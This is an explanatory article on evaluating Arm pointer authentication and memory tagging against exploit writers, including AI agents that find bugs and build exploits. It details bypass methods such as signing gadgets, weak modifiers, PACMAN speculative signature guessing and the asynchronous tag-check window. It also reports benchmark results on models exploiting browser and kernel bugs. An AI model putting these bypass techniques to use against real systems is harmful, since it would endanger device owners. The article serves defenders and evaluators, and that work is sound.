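# Hardware memory-integrity protections against automated and AI-driven exploitation: how to judge whether they hold

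## How memory-corruption exploits work and what hardware checks try to stop

In C and C++, the programmer decides when to reserve a piece of memory, how far into it the program may read or write, and when to give it back. Neither language catches most mistakes in these decisions. A mistake that lets a program read or write memory it should not is called a memory-corruption bug. These bugs are one of the oldest problems in computer security and still one of the most common. *Penetrating Shields* (Na, Emer and Yan, 2023) cites data from Google and Microsoft in which they make up nearly 70% of the security bugs found.

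An exploit is an input or program that uses a bug to do something useful to an attacker, such as running code or reading another user's files. One bug is rarely enough against a modern phone or browser, so attackers build an exploit chain, a sequence of bugs and techniques that together give control of the system. A mitigation leaves the bug in place but makes it harder to exploit. Compilers and operating systems have supplied mitigations for decades, and processors now supply some too. The two that matter most here are Arm features. Pointer authentication signs the addresses a program stores so that forged ones fail, and memory tagging blocks an access when the tag on an address does not match the tag on the memory. How effective they are depends on who is attacking, and the attackers now include AI systems that can find bugs and write exploits.

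### From a stale pointer to control

Suppose a chat server written in C++ keeps a session record in memory for each user. The record holds the user's display name and two pointers, which are stored memory addresses. One points to a buffer for incoming notices and the other to a clean-up function. The server also keeps pointers to the record in the list of online users and in the member list of each group chat. A rarely used error path frees the record, giving its memory back, and removes the pointer from the online list but not from the group's member list.

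The group now holds a stale pointer, often called a dangling pointer. This causes no harm until the allocator, the code that hands out memory, gives the same memory to something else and the group code follows its old pointer. The server then treats whatever is now at that address as a session record, an error called a use-after-free.

Suppose the attacker first gets the server to place one of its own objects there, and this object stores an address where the session record stored the display name. The attacker then uses a second account to ask who is in the group. The server returns the address as if it were a name, so the attacker learns where something is in memory.

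Next the attacker repeats the trick, but fills the freed memory with a message whose bytes imitate a session record and include a buffer address the attacker has chosen. When the group code copies a notice into that "buffer", it writes the attacker's text at the chosen address, and when it reads the buffer back, it discloses whatever is stored there. The attacker can send more fake records with different addresses as often as needed. Exploit writers call such a reusable ability a primitive, and they most want to be able to read and write at chosen addresses. In *SoK*, a 2013 survey that still supplies the standard model of these attacks, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues draw this part as a loop because each corrupted pointer can cause further memory errors.

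An attacker with a write primitive can finish the exploit in two ways. One is to hijack the program's control flow. If the attacker overwrites the address of the clean-up function, the server's next call to that function goes to an address the attacker chose. The other is a data-only attack, which changes the data a program acts on without redirecting which code runs. For example, the attacker might set the flag that marks an account as an administrator. The server then grants the privileges while running only the code its programmers wrote. Data-only attacks can go further. *SoK*, a newer survey by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert of how mitigations fail, counts them as a practical way to make a program perform arbitrary computations.

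Real targets add steps to this sequence. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits exploitation of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, into 16 separately tested capabilities, from reaching the faulty line of code to running code of the attacker's choice. V8 confines its objects to a sandbox, so reading and writing inside the sandbox ranks a tier below reading and writing anywhere in the process.

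### Where each protection acts

Memory tagging acts earliest on this path. When the allocator frees the session record, it can give that memory a new tag. The group's stale pointer still has the old tag, so its first use will usually fail, before the attacker has any primitive.

Under the next defence, address space layout randomisation (ASLR), the operating system places code and data at random locations, so an attacker who can write anywhere does not know where to aim. In the chat server, the leaked "display name" gave the attacker that information, and real attacks use leaks in the same way. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012, against targets such as Flash, Firefox and Internet Explorer, and all six used a leak to defeat randomisation. In three of them, the attacker overwrote the recorded length of a string and then had the program read the string out.

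Several more protections guard the moment when the program uses a corrupted code address:

- Non-executable memory stops the processor from running bytes in areas meant for data, so an attacker cannot simply send machine code and jump to it. Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program, often by chaining short fragments that each end in a return instruction (return-oriented programming).
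- Control-flow integrity checks that an indirect call or jump goes to a target the program's design allows.
- A shadow stack keeps a protected second copy of each return address and compares the two when a function returns. An older relative, the stack canary, is a random value beside the return address. It catches an overflow that runs across it but not a write aimed straight at the address.
- Pointer authentication makes the forged address of the clean-up function fail because it lacks a valid signature.

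Checks on calls and returns do not stop an attacker who sets the administrator flag. Pointer authentication helps against this data-only attack only if the program also signs the data pointers that the attacker has to forge. Memory tagging can stop both this attack and one that hijacks calls or returns, because it checks the stale pointer before the two attacks diverge. If the stale pointer passes the tag check, the data-only attack is still possible.

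### Why not just fix the bugs?

Szekeres and colleagues consider it infeasible to find and fix every memory-corruption bug, and unrealistic to rewrite billions of lines of C and C++ in safer languages. The kernel at the core of the Linux operating system, for example, has more than 30 million lines of C. Since 2016 Google has continuously tested it with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program mutated inputs and watches for crashes. But Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, report a use-after-free in the kernel's networking code that survived from January 2022 to March 2026. The bug appeared only when two threads reached different parts of the code within a very short time of each other, and a fuzzer gets no signal that it is getting close to such a bug.

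Fixes also take time to reach devices. An n-day is a bug whose fix is public but not yet installed on every device. Lee and Brumley note that Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 bug against the deployed version, even if the bug is an n-day.

Software could in principle check every memory access, but Szekeres and colleagues report that SoftBound, a compiler-based scheme whose bounds checks are proven complete, slows programs by 67% on average. They also found that protections rarely become widely used if they slow programs by more than about 10%. The case for putting checks in the processor is that they slow programs far less there.

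Since every mitigation has holes, vendors combine several, an approach they call defence in depth. If two layers each stop nine attacks in ten and fail independently, one attack in a hundred gets through. But if a single leaked secret defeats both, one in ten gets through, the same as with one layer.

ASLR and pointer authentication share a weakness because both depend on the attacker not knowing a secret. Researchers have defeated each of them through speculative execution, in which a processor does work ahead of time based on a guess and leaves traces that can reveal secrets. Na and colleagues examined 20 defences and judged 10 likely to fall to the same approach. They distinguish checks that an attacker can spoof after learning a secret from checks whose inputs the attacker cannot alter.

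Layered defences can also fail when each relies on a guarantee that the other does not provide. Jacobs and colleagues built a graph of exploit steps and marked which steps each defence blocks. Control-flow integrity in C code and the memory-safe language Rust each prevented hijacking when analysed alone. When they were combined in one program, hijacking became possible because the C code could corrupt a code pointer that the Rust code then used without a check. Of 55 minimal combinations of early-stage defences that blocked every modelled attack on C code by themselves, only four still did so when the C code was combined with Rust. These results come from modelled designs, so they show which gaps are possible rather than how often attackers use them.

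### Experts, older tools and AI agents

Human experts read code slowly, but an experienced exploit writer can look at a bug and quickly rule out most of the techniques that will not work on it.

Fuzzers speed up the search for crashes, but they do badly on bugs that need a long, exact exchange of messages with the target, such as one side of a complex network protocol. Automatic exploit generators work from a crash, but Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym* that they often assume a particular type of bug, a fixed primitive, a known memory layout or disabled defences. A protection that breaks one of those assumptions can stop the generator outright, so these tools are a poor substitute for an adaptive attacker.

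An AI agent, a language model that runs tools in a loop, can work on all of these stages. It reads code, guesses at a flaw, writes a test, and revises the guess when the test fails. Bajaj and colleagues describe how an agent and a human expert divided the work on their kernel bug. The agent linked the relevant functions and steered the fuzzer towards them. After the crash, it worked out the cause within several hours, with no manual effort. It then spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's own hardening checks. The human expert found a way around the check through an unrelated part of the kernel, and the agent completed the exploit with some further guidance on memory allocation.

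That agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, and the point where it got stuck is not a fixed limit. Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, went from a supplied bug to code execution on 18 of Lee and Brumley's 41 V8 bugs without expert help. So "an AI did it" can mean an agent working alone or an agent working with experts, and a result for one does not show what the other can do.

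### The claim sheet

Any claim that a protection held or failed applies to a particular attack on a particular system. Six fields specify such a claim, and the table lists them for two results from May 2026. One is an exploit by the security company Calif against Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), Apple's package of protections built around memory tagging. The other is the Linux kernel part of the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

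| Field | Calif's exploit | Kernel tasks of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Asset protected | Control of the macOS kernel | A secret that only kernel-level control can reach |
| Attacker's starting access | Unprivileged local user | Unprivileged process in a sandbox |
| Bug supplied? | No; the team found two with help from Mythos Preview | Yes, with a triggering input and a description, but no patch |
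| Chip and system build | Apple M5, macOS 26.4.1 (25E253), kernel MIE on | x86 virtual machine, vulnerable kernel version, standard defences off in the main test |
| What counts as success | A root shell (full administrator access), by a data-only route | The secret, obtained through the supplied bug |
| Budget of time and money | 25 April, when the bugs turned up, to 1 May; expert team plus AI; no cost given | Two hours and one attempt per task; about $35 per task for GPT-5.5, averaged over the whole benchmark |

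If the fields are left blank, Calif's result becomes "AI breaks Apple's memory protection in a week". Calif also reports that Apple's own research found that MIE disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS. Both statements can be true because Apple's research concerned known chains on iPhones, while Calif used new bugs on a Mac and started with an account on it. Starting access alone makes a large difference. According to Bajaj and colleagues, Apple pays up to $2 million for an iPhone-class attack that begins remotely and needs no click from the victim.

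The build field has to name more than the chip, because a processor may support memory tagging while the program under attack runs with it off. *A Comprehensive and Cross-Platform Test Suite for Memory Safety* (Song, Ying and colleagues, 2021) measures the processor, operating system, compiler and basic libraries together, because a test can detect that a check exists without showing whether hardware or software performs it. The x86 machines in the benchmark column have neither Arm's pointer authentication nor its memory tagging, so their scores are evidence about attackers and not about those protections.

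The word "success" is just as ambiguous. In Lee and Brumley's main test, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 bugs but reached code execution on none. The same runs could make the model look like a dangerous attacker or a harmless one, depending on whether success means causing a crash or taking control of the program.

An attack's budget includes the rule for when to stop, and that rule matters most when the attack fails. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro up to 2,000 turns (model responses) on each of 21 V8 tasks. When a run ended as soon as the model stopped work, the model achieved 32.4% of the capabilities on the ladder. The researchers then made it continue, restarted it from a summary whenever it kept stopping, and had it record "impossible" goals as unproven. The score rose to 67.0% with the same turn limit.

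## Testing what pointer authentication guarantees

In the chat server, pointer authentication causes a crash instead of a jump to the forged clean-up function. How well this protects the server depends on how easily an attacker can get a valid signature and how much damage they can do without one.

### Signing and checking a pointer

A pointer on a modern processor takes up 64 bits, but the address inside it usually needs far fewer. Arm's designers used the spare bits at the top for a signature. Azad (2019), then a researcher in Google's Project Zero team, explains the scheme in a study of the iPhone XS. It works in four steps:

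1. Before storing a pointer, the program runs a signing instruction. The instruction selects one of the processor's secret 128-bit keys and supplies a modifier, a 64-bit value that stands for the context in which the pointer belongs.
2. The processor feeds the pointer, the key and the modifier into a cipher. Arm recommends one called QARMA, but chip makers can use their own. The output is 64 bits long, and the processor keeps only as much of it as fits into the spare bits. This shortened output is the signature, or pointer authentication code (PAC).
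3. Before using the pointer, the program runs an authentication instruction with the same key and modifier. The processor computes the signature again and compares the two.
4. If they match, the processor removes the signature and restores the plain address. If they differ, it puts an error code in the top bits, and the program crashes when it tries to follow the pointer.

In the later Armv8.6 architecture, a failed check itself raises a fault, as Iravani, Peri and colleagues note in *LIPPEN* (2026). This difference matters for one of the attacks below.

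Ordinary programs cannot read the keys, because the processor holds them in registers that only more privileged code can access. Two of the five keys sign pointers to code, two sign pointers to data, and one signs larger blocks of data. Because code and data pointers are signed with different keys, an attacker cannot substitute a signed data pointer for a signed code pointer.

The modifier ties a signature to one context. *PACMAN* (Ravichandran, Na and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a return address. When a function starts, the program signs its return address, using the current stack position as the modifier. When the function ends, the program checks the address against the same position. If an attacker substitutes a return address signed at a different stack position, the check will almost certainly fail.

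A passed check therefore shows only that, barring a lucky guess, code with access to the key signed this address with this modifier at some point. The LLVM compiler project's *Pointer Authentication* says the technique offers "strong probabilistic protection" against attackers who use memory bugs to take control of a program, and adds that a language's compiled code has to adopt it consistently.

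### How address size sets the signature length

In Arm's pseudocode, which Azad reprints, the signature fills all the bits above the address except bit 55. The processor uses that bit to determine whether the address is in the lower or upper half of the address space. Operating systems usually give the lower half to programs and the upper half to the kernel. If the address takes up v bits, the signature has 63 − v bits.

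Software can also reserve the top byte of a pointer for its own use, which takes eight more bits from the signature and leaves 55 − v. Memory tagging stores its 4-bit tag in that byte, so the two protections need some of the same pointer bits.

| Address bits (v) | Signature bits, top byte free | Signature bits, top byte reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31 | 23 |
| 39 | 24 | 16 |
| 47 | 16 | 8 |
| 48 | 15 | 7 |
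| 52 | 11 | 3 |

If the signature can use the top byte, the smallest and largest address sizes here leave 31 and 11 bits for it, the same range that Ravichandran and colleagues report. Azad's talk *iOS Kernel PAC, One Year Later* uses the 39-bit address as its worked example. Apple's M1 chip has 16-bit signatures, which is consistent with 47 address bits plus the bit that selects the upper or lower half of the address space.

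Each bit lost from a signature doubles the chance that a random guess passes, so reserving the top byte makes a correct guess 256 times as likely. The pseudocode determines separately for code and data pointers whether the top byte is reserved, so one program can have long signatures on its function pointers and short ones on its data pointers. Knowing only that a system has pointer authentication therefore tells you very little about its strength, because a guess might pass once in 128 attempts (7 bits) or once in 16.8 million (24 bits).

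### The odds with a 16-bit signature

A 16-bit signature has 65,536 possible values. Only one is correct for a given address, key and modifier, so a single guess has about a 0.0015% chance of success.

If the key stays the same after a wrong guess, as it might when a service restarts crashed workers without renewing the key, the attacker can rule out each value that fails. Finding the correct value then takes about 32,769 guesses on average and at most 65,536.

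If the program gets a fresh key after every crash, earlier failures no longer rule out any values, so the average rises to 65,536 guesses, with no upper limit. The attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within about 45,400 guesses and a 37% chance of not having succeeded after 65,536.

Renewing the key thus only doubles the expected number of guesses. The crashes are the bigger obstacle, since each one takes time and may alert someone. A wrong guess against a kernel crashes the whole machine. If a restart takes 30 seconds, 65,536 attempts take nearly 23 days of rebooting, which the owner of a phone would notice. An attacker who could guess without causing crashes would avoid nearly all of this delay and risk of detection.

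### What the check does not cover

Pointer authentication protects only what the program signs. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, macOS signs return addresses, the tables C++ programs use to find their functions, and several similar structures. The administrator flag is not a pointer. A program could sign it with the fifth key, but would have to do so for every such value.

Most programs also leave most of their data pointers unsigned, and the slowdown from signing them is a likely reason. Iravani and colleagues cite measurements from PARTS, an earlier research system, on a small benchmark suite. Signing code pointers slowed the programs by less than 0.5%, while signing all data pointers slowed them by about 20%.

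A pointer's signature also stays valid after the program frees the object. The group's stale pointer to the session record is a real pointer that the chat server created. If the server had signed it, the signature would still be valid after the record was freed, and the use-after-free would go ahead. Pointer authentication could stop the attack only later, when the server uses the fake buffer address or the fake clean-up function.

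An attacker can also reuse a signed pointer without knowing the key, which is called pointer substitution. Someone who can read and write the server's memory can copy a validly signed function address from one record into another. The check passes if both places use the same key and modifier.

Arm's design offers some resistance to attackers who can already read and write memory, because reading any number of signed pointers does not make it easier to compute a new signature. But these attackers can still substitute pointers, change unsigned data, and look for code that will sign a pointer for them. They also don't need to forge a signature if a data-only attack achieves their goal, as it did for Calif on the M5.

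### Weak modifiers

The more pointers share a modifier, the more options an attacker has for substituting one for another. Azad examined a routine in the iPhone XS kernel that uses both a strong and a weak modifier. When the routine looks up a function in an object's table, it checks the entry with a modifier made from the entry's location and a constant, so a pointer copied from elsewhere will almost certainly fail. A few instructions later, the routine loads another function pointer from ordinary writable memory and checks it with a modifier of zero, so any code pointer signed with the same key and a zero modifier will pass.

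That second check was close to the best case for an attacker with write access to the kernel. By forging one kind of signature, with one key and a zero modifier, the attacker could make the kernel call any function with up to four chosen arguments, despite the stronger checks elsewhere in the routine.

The fix is to make modifiers more specific. Iravani and colleagues report that xalancbmk, an XML-processing program used as a standard benchmark, has 32,097 pointer variables of 2,558 types. If the modifier depends only on type, about 12.5 variables share each one on average. A research scheme called RSTI, which also considers a pointer's scope, location and access rights, distinguishes 14,073 contexts, or about 2.3 variables each. Some modifiers are shared by more variables than these averages, though, and an attacker will look for the one shared by the most useful pointers.

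More specific modifiers can require more signing code, which attackers can target. If the modifier includes the location where a pointer is stored, a program that copies an object has to authenticate each signed pointer in it and sign it again for the new location.

### Signing gadgets

A signing gadget is existing code that an attacker can use to sign a pointer of their choice. In Azad's example, a function reads a pointer from memory, signs it and writes it back. An attacker who can write to memory puts a chosen address where the function will read it, triggers the function and collects the signed pointer. A stronger cipher or a longer key does not prevent this, because the program itself makes the signature. Azad calls this a known limitation of the design.

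On the original version of the architecture, the repair of authenticating a pointer before signing it again could still fail. In Arm's pseudocode, when a program signs a pointer whose top bits already contain an error code, the processor computes the correct signature for the clean address and then inverts one known bit. If code authenticates a forged pointer and signs it again without following it, the resulting signature is therefore wrong in only that bit, and an attacker who can read the result can correct it. If the processor faults at the failed check, as in Armv8.6, the program never reaches the second signing.

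Developers can remove the signing gadgets they find, but a new compiler version or new code can introduce others. An evaluator should therefore search the compiled program that ships. The source code may not show where the compiler has moved an unprotected pointer into memory.

### Keys and implementation flaws

The hardware does little to manage the keys. Azad identified three weaknesses that this could create against an attacker with access to kernel memory:

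- The key registers lose their contents when a processor core sleeps. Unless a more privileged layer looks after the keys, the kernel has to keep a copy in memory, where the attacker may be able to read it.
- The signing instructions work the same way in an ordinary program and in the kernel. If both use the same keys, a program can sign kernel pointers for itself. Black Hat's *Apple PAC Four Years Later*, a set of conference slides, points out that the architecture has only one set of keys for programs, the kernel and the hypervisor.
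- All the pointer-signing instructions run the same algorithm. An attacker who can replace one key with another can use a signing gadget for the first key to make signatures for the second.

These predictions were based on Arm's specification, and Apple had already departed from it to make such attacks harder. Azad still found a way to forge kernel signatures on iOS 12.1.1, starting from an existing exploit that could read and write kernel memory. Apple mostly fixed the flaw in iOS 12.1.3.

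In the summary of the 2020 talk, Azad counts five kernel bypasses reported to Apple in February 2019 and five new ones on iOS 13.3 about a year later. Azad considered Apple's design "a dramatic improvement on the ARMv8.3 standard" but thought it had fundamental problems against attackers who already had access to kernel memory. Beer (2019), also of Project Zero, exploited a heap overflow outside the kernel to chain function calls in an unsandboxed process with root privileges, despite Apple's pointer authentication.

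One skilled researcher found the ten kernel bypasses over a short period, and others remained after the first five were fixed. This shows that a strong cipher is poor evidence that the whole protection is strong. The results are old and come from old systems, so we can't infer from them how many bypasses remain on a current iPhone.

### Guessing without crashes

Ravichandran and colleagues found a way to avoid the crashes that make guessing signatures so difficult. They test each signature during speculative execution, after the processor has mispredicted which way a branch in the program will go. The processor later discards this work, so a wrong signature does not cause a crash.

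The PACMAN attack needs a piece of kernel code that authenticates a pointer and then uses it, on a path that the attacker can make the processor take by mistake. If the guessed signature is right, the processor accesses the address before it discards the work, which leaves a trace in the translation lookaside buffer, a small cache of recent address translations. A wrong guess leaves no such trace. An unprivileged program can tell whether a guess was right by timing its own memory accesses, and try the next value if it was wrong.

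On the M1, each run took 2.69 milliseconds, according to the slides for *PACMAN*. At that rate, trying all 65,536 values takes 2.94 minutes, and finding the right one takes about half that on average. This is so much faster than 23 days of rebooting that a 16-bit signature is a weak obstacle.

The researchers measured the timing on a kernel module they wrote for the test, and expected the attack to be slower on real kernel code. They also found 55,159 places in Apple's kernel that fit the pattern, but did not analyse how many an attacker could use. The attack requires a precise timer, which the M1 does not give to ordinary programs by default, and a separate memory-corruption bug, because an attacker who knows the right signature must still overwrite the pointer. With both in place, the team hijacked the control flow of a protected kernel module.

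As a software repair, Arm recommends stripping the signature from the pointer immediately after the check. The processor then accesses the address whether the guess was right or wrong, so the trace no longer reveals which it was. This is safe only if a failed check raises its own fault, since stripping also removes the error code that would otherwise cause the crash. Arm has also added an optional processor feature, FEAT_FPACC_SPEC, meant to make passed and failed checks look the same from outside. Iravani and colleagues object that both repairs let the processor use forged pointers in work it later discards, which helps other speculative attacks.

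*Janus* (Ouyang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an Arm board that has the new feature and found that a failed check stopped speculative execution before it could access memory. That result alone does not rule out PACMAN. If execution stops after a wrong guess but continues after a right one, an attacker can still tell them apart. A useful test therefore has to compare what happens after right and wrong guesses.

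Their own defence uses the compiler to make the modifier depend on the true outcome of the branch, so even the right signature fails on a mispredicted path. They report that it withstood the public PACMAN exploit. It slowed a standard set of benchmarks by 3.85% on average and real applications by 2.97% to 7.80%. Developers must recompile their programs to use it.

These results don't show whether pointer authentication holds on Apple's newer chips. Apple uses its own version of pointer authentication and documents its hardware so sparsely that Ravichandran and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the M1's memory system before they could attack it. A result on the M1 or on an Arm board is a reason to run the same test on an A19 or M5, where speculative leaks could also expose memory tags.

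### Two bypasses that attackers used

Research shows what is possible, but two flaws in Apple's products also show what attackers have found worth using.

Apple fixed CVE-2025-31201 in April 2025, in iOS 18.4.1 and updates to its other systems, by removing the vulnerable code. According to Apple's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-31201* (2025), the flaw might have let an attacker who could already read and write memory bypass pointer authentication. Apple knew of a report that someone had used the flaw in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on specific iPhone users. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 17 April. In September 2026 the researcher Bill Marczak tentatively attributed the attack to the spyware company NSO Group.

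CVE-2024-27834 took much longer to reach the catalogue. According to RodHat's *CISA adds Apple CVE-2024-27834 to KEV* (2026), Manfred Paul found the flaw in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, and reportedly demonstrated it at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in March 2024. Apple tightened the relevant checks that May. The description in Intruder's *CVE-2024-27834* (2024) again assumes an attacker who can already read and write memory. CISA did not list the flaw until 4 November 2026, according to Marcus Lee (2026) in *Weekly Security Brief*.

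On the same day, the security company Sekoia published *Poisoned Source* (2026), about a campaign that infected phones through compromised and fake websites. Sekoia attributed it to APT29, which Antoniuk's *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (2026) describes as widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service. FORSMILE's *【緊急】Apple CVE-2024-27834* (2026), a Japanese summary of Sekoia's findings, reports that the attackers used the flaw as the second stage of an exploit chain for iOS 16.7, after another flaw, CVE-2025-43529. Sekoia expected the chain to work on iOS 16.0 to 17.4.

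Apple fixed the pointer-authentication flaw in iOS 17.5, which is where that range ends. The first-stage flaw has a 2025 number, so Apple probably fixed it later. If so, the first stage might still have worked on some versions of iOS where this bypass did not. Other parts of the chain may have had the same limit, but fixing the bypass most likely protected phones that still had the first-stage flaw.

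In both cases, the attackers could already read and write memory but still needed another flaw to continue along their chosen route. Pointer authentication was a hard barrier here. A hard barrier closes a route unless the attacker learns a secret or finds a new flaw, while friction only makes an attack slower or more tedious. Researchers had the same experience. In *Attacking iPhone XS Max*, a 2019 Black Hat talk, Tielei Wang and Hao Xu of Team Pangu reported that pointer authentication had made many of their own kernel bugs unexploitable. They succeeded with an old kernel bug that still worked.

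This evidence has two limits. First, attackers can reuse a bypass with every suitable memory-corruption bug until the vendor fixes it, so it may add little effort to each attack. Second, catalogues of exploited bypasses include only attacks that needed one, so they omit data-only chains, which don't need to defeat pointer authentication. We therefore cannot tell from two known cases how often pointer authentication stops an attack or how often attackers go around it.

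Severity scores do not help either. Apple describes what the two flaws allow in the same words, yet one scores 9.8 out of 10 and the other 5.5. CISA titles the 2025 flaw "Arbitrary Read and Write Vulnerability", although an attacker must already be able to read and write memory before exploiting it. An evaluator who sorts flaws by score or title could easily overlook a bypass that completes an exploit chain.

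### Encrypting the whole pointer

Signatures are short because the address stays readable. Iravani and colleagues propose encrypting all 64 bits of the pointer instead. Their design, LIPPEN, combines one part of the modifier with the unused bits of the pointer and, if necessary, another part with the key. It then encrypts the result with a fast cipher called PRINCEv2. To use the pointer, the processor decrypts it and checks that the unused bits contain the expected value.

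With 16 check bits, a random value has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing LIPPEN's check, the same as with a 16-bit signature. But with pointer authentication the attacker chooses the address and guesses only the signature, whereas a value that passes LIPPEN's check decrypts to an unpredictable address. To reach a chosen address under LIPPEN, the attacker has to find one value among 2⁶⁴. Trying them all at PACMAN's speed on the M1 would take about 1.6 billion years.

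The slowdown looks similar to that of existing hardware. On a simple RISC-V core that the team built on a reprogrammable chip, protecting return addresses slowed a standard benchmark suite by 2.9%, compared with 3.6% for the team's own version of pointer authentication. They left out some C++ benchmarks because the standard error-handling code would have used encrypted pointers without decrypting them. Adopting the design would therefore require changes to system libraries as well as new chips.

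Encrypting pointers solves the guessing problem but little else. The same pointer, key and modifier always produce the same encrypted value, so an attacker can still copy a valid pointer to another place that uses the same modifier. Code that encrypts a pointer taken from writable memory would be as useful to an attacker as a signing gadget is now. The design also relies on the kernel to protect the key, so it does not protect against the attackers in Azad's study, who could already read kernel memory. Neither of the two bypasses used against iPhones is known to have involved guessing.

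### Checks for an evaluator

- Work out the signature length for code and data pointers separately, with memory tagging switched on if the product will use it.
- List which pointers the shipped build signs and count how many share each combination of key and modifier. Start with zero modifiers on pointers in writable memory.
- Find out whether a failed check raises a fault immediately or only when the program follows the pointer.
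- Crash the target repeatedly. Record whether the keys change, how long a restart takes, and whether anything limits or reports the crashes.
- On the exact chip, compare the traces that right and wrong signatures leave in discarded speculative work.
- Search the compiled program for code that signs values from writable memory, and repeat the search after each major compiler or system update.
- Give the testers the ability to read and write memory from the start, and ask them to reach the protected asset by any route. If they succeed, record whether they had to bypass pointer authentication at all.

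## Testing what memory tagging guarantees

Pointer authentication accepts the chat server's stale pointer, but memory tagging can stop it at its first use. Because there are only 16 tags, some bad accesses pass by chance. How many pass depends on the type of bug, how the allocator picks tags, and whether the attacker can learn the tags.

### How a tag check works

Arm describes the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), in its white paper on the feature, as a lock on the memory and a key in the pointer:

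1. The processor treats memory as a row of 16-byte pieces and keeps a 4-bit tag for each one.
2. When a program asks for memory, the allocator rounds the request up to whole pieces, picks a tag from 0 to 15 and sets it on all of them.
3. The allocator writes the same tag into four of the unused top bits of the pointer it returns. Any copy of the pointer keeps the tag.
4. At each read or write, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag. If they differ, it reports an error.
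5. When the program frees the memory, the allocator can set a new tag, so that old pointers no longer match.

The processor only compares tags. The allocator chooses them, so two products with the same chip can give different guarantees. The products can also differ in which memory they protect. Arm had to change only the Linux kernel and the standard C library to protect the heap, the memory that programs reserve as they run. Developers have to recompile their programs to protect the stack, which holds each function's local variables.

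### An overflow and a use-after-free

Suppose the chat server reserves 32 bytes for a group's name, and the next 32 bytes hold something else. The allocator tags the first buffer 4 and the second 1, the values used in an example in *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne® Processors* (Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues, 2025). An attacker then sends a 40-byte name. The first 32 bytes fit, but the 33rd would land in memory tagged 1. Because the server is writing through a pointer tagged 4, the processor reports a mismatch. If the allocator never gives neighbouring buffers the same tag, the check catches this overflow every time, even if the attacker knows both tags.

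Rounding lets some small overflows go undetected. If the name buffer were 20 bytes long, the allocator would tag 32 bytes, and the processor would not detect an overflow of up to 12 bytes. Those bytes would land in padding, so they would not damage the neighbour.

The guarantee also assumes that the overflow runs through the neighbouring object. Some bugs let an attacker skip the neighbour and write to an object further away. If tags are random, that object's tag matches the pointer's one time in 16.

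The same calculation applies to the use-after-free. Suppose the session record has tag 9. The server frees it, and the allocator gives the memory to the attacker's message under a new random tag. The stale pointer still has tag 9, so it has a 1/16 (6.25%) chance of matching the new tag. The check fails the other 93.75% of the time.

The attack on the chat server uses the stale pointer twice, first to leak an address and then to use the fake record. If the allocator draws a fresh tag each time it reuses the memory, both uses pass the tag check in only one of 256 attempts. But the leaked address is a pointer with its tag in the top bits, so the attacker can aim the fake buffer pointer at that object without guessing the tag.

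Kaushik and colleagues cite Microsoft's analysis of memory-safety vulnerabilities. Heap overflows into a neighbouring allocation, which tagging can always catch, made up about 13% of the vulnerabilities. Use-after-frees made up about 26%, and heap accesses that skip past the neighbouring allocation about 27%. Tagging catches bugs in these last two groups only with some probability, and they account for roughly four fifths of the bugs in all three groups.

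### How the allocator changes the odds

The 1-in-16 figure assumes that the allocator uses all 16 tags and picks them independently. Real allocators often do neither.

| Tagging scheme | Chance of missing an overflow into the neighbour | Chance of missing a use-after-free |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random tags | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 |
| 15 random tags, one reserved | 1 in 15 | 1 in 15 |
| Odd and even tags alternate | None | 1 in 8 |
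| Fixed tags in rotation | None | Certain to miss if the new object fills the same slot |

Reserving a tag only slightly raises the chance that a blind guess succeeds. *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chrome's allocator, PartitionAlloc, reserves tag 0 for unallocated memory, and that the Linux kernel commonly reserves tag 15 for pointers that may access anything. Each has 15 of the 16 tags left, so a guess succeeds 6.7% of the time instead of 6.25%.

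Alternating odd and even tags, as Android's allocator Scudo does by default, makes a bigger difference. Neighbouring slots then always have different tags, but each slot can have only eight. On a default Android set-up, a stale pointer in a use-after-free therefore has a 1 in 8 chance of matching, rather than 1 in 16.

The chance of catching a stale pointer also depends on how many times the memory has been reused. When a program frees an object, Scudo picks a new tag that differs from the old one, so a stale pointer always fails on the first reuse. With all 16 tags in play, it has a 1 in 15 chance of matching on the second reuse, and after that the odds settle close to 1 in 16. An attacker who knows this will have the server free and reuse the memory at least twice before using the stale pointer. PartitionAlloc adds one to the tag at each free, which makes the next tag predictable. An attacker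 who could count the frees exactly could wait for the old tag to return, but Kim and colleagues think this is hard in a real exploit.

The evaluator can easily run the shipped allocator through many thousands of allocations and record how often neighbours share a tag and how often an old tag returns after one, two or more reuses.

### Synchronous and asynchronous checks

In synchronous mode, a tag mismatch stops the program at the offending instruction, before the read or write takes effect. In asynchronous mode, the processor completes the access and sets a flag. The operating system checks the flag the next time the program enters the kernel, so an attacker can use the time in between.

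Brand (2023), in *MTE As Implemented, Part 1*, measured this window for Project Zero on pre-production hardware. A program enters the kernel when it makes a system call (a request to the operating system) or when a timer interrupts it, which happened every 4 milliseconds on the test system. An attacker who avoids system calls and cannot predict the timer has a 5% chance of being interrupted during an exploit that lasts 0.2 milliseconds. Brand took 95% as roughly the reliability a skilled attacker would want, so the exploit must finish within 0.2 milliseconds.

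Asynchronous tagging reports a bad access only after a delay, which is long enough for some attacks. Brand used a simulated bug in a small JavaScript interpreter to tamper with data that the program's own crash handler relies on, so that the handler treated the tag failure as harmless. This took 0.076 milliseconds. In a second demonstration, the thread that had made the bad access got another thread to carry out the rest of the exploit. Brand concluded that asynchronous tagging can only be a "soft" mitigation, meaning that an attacker has to develop a way round it once for each target and can then reuse that method.

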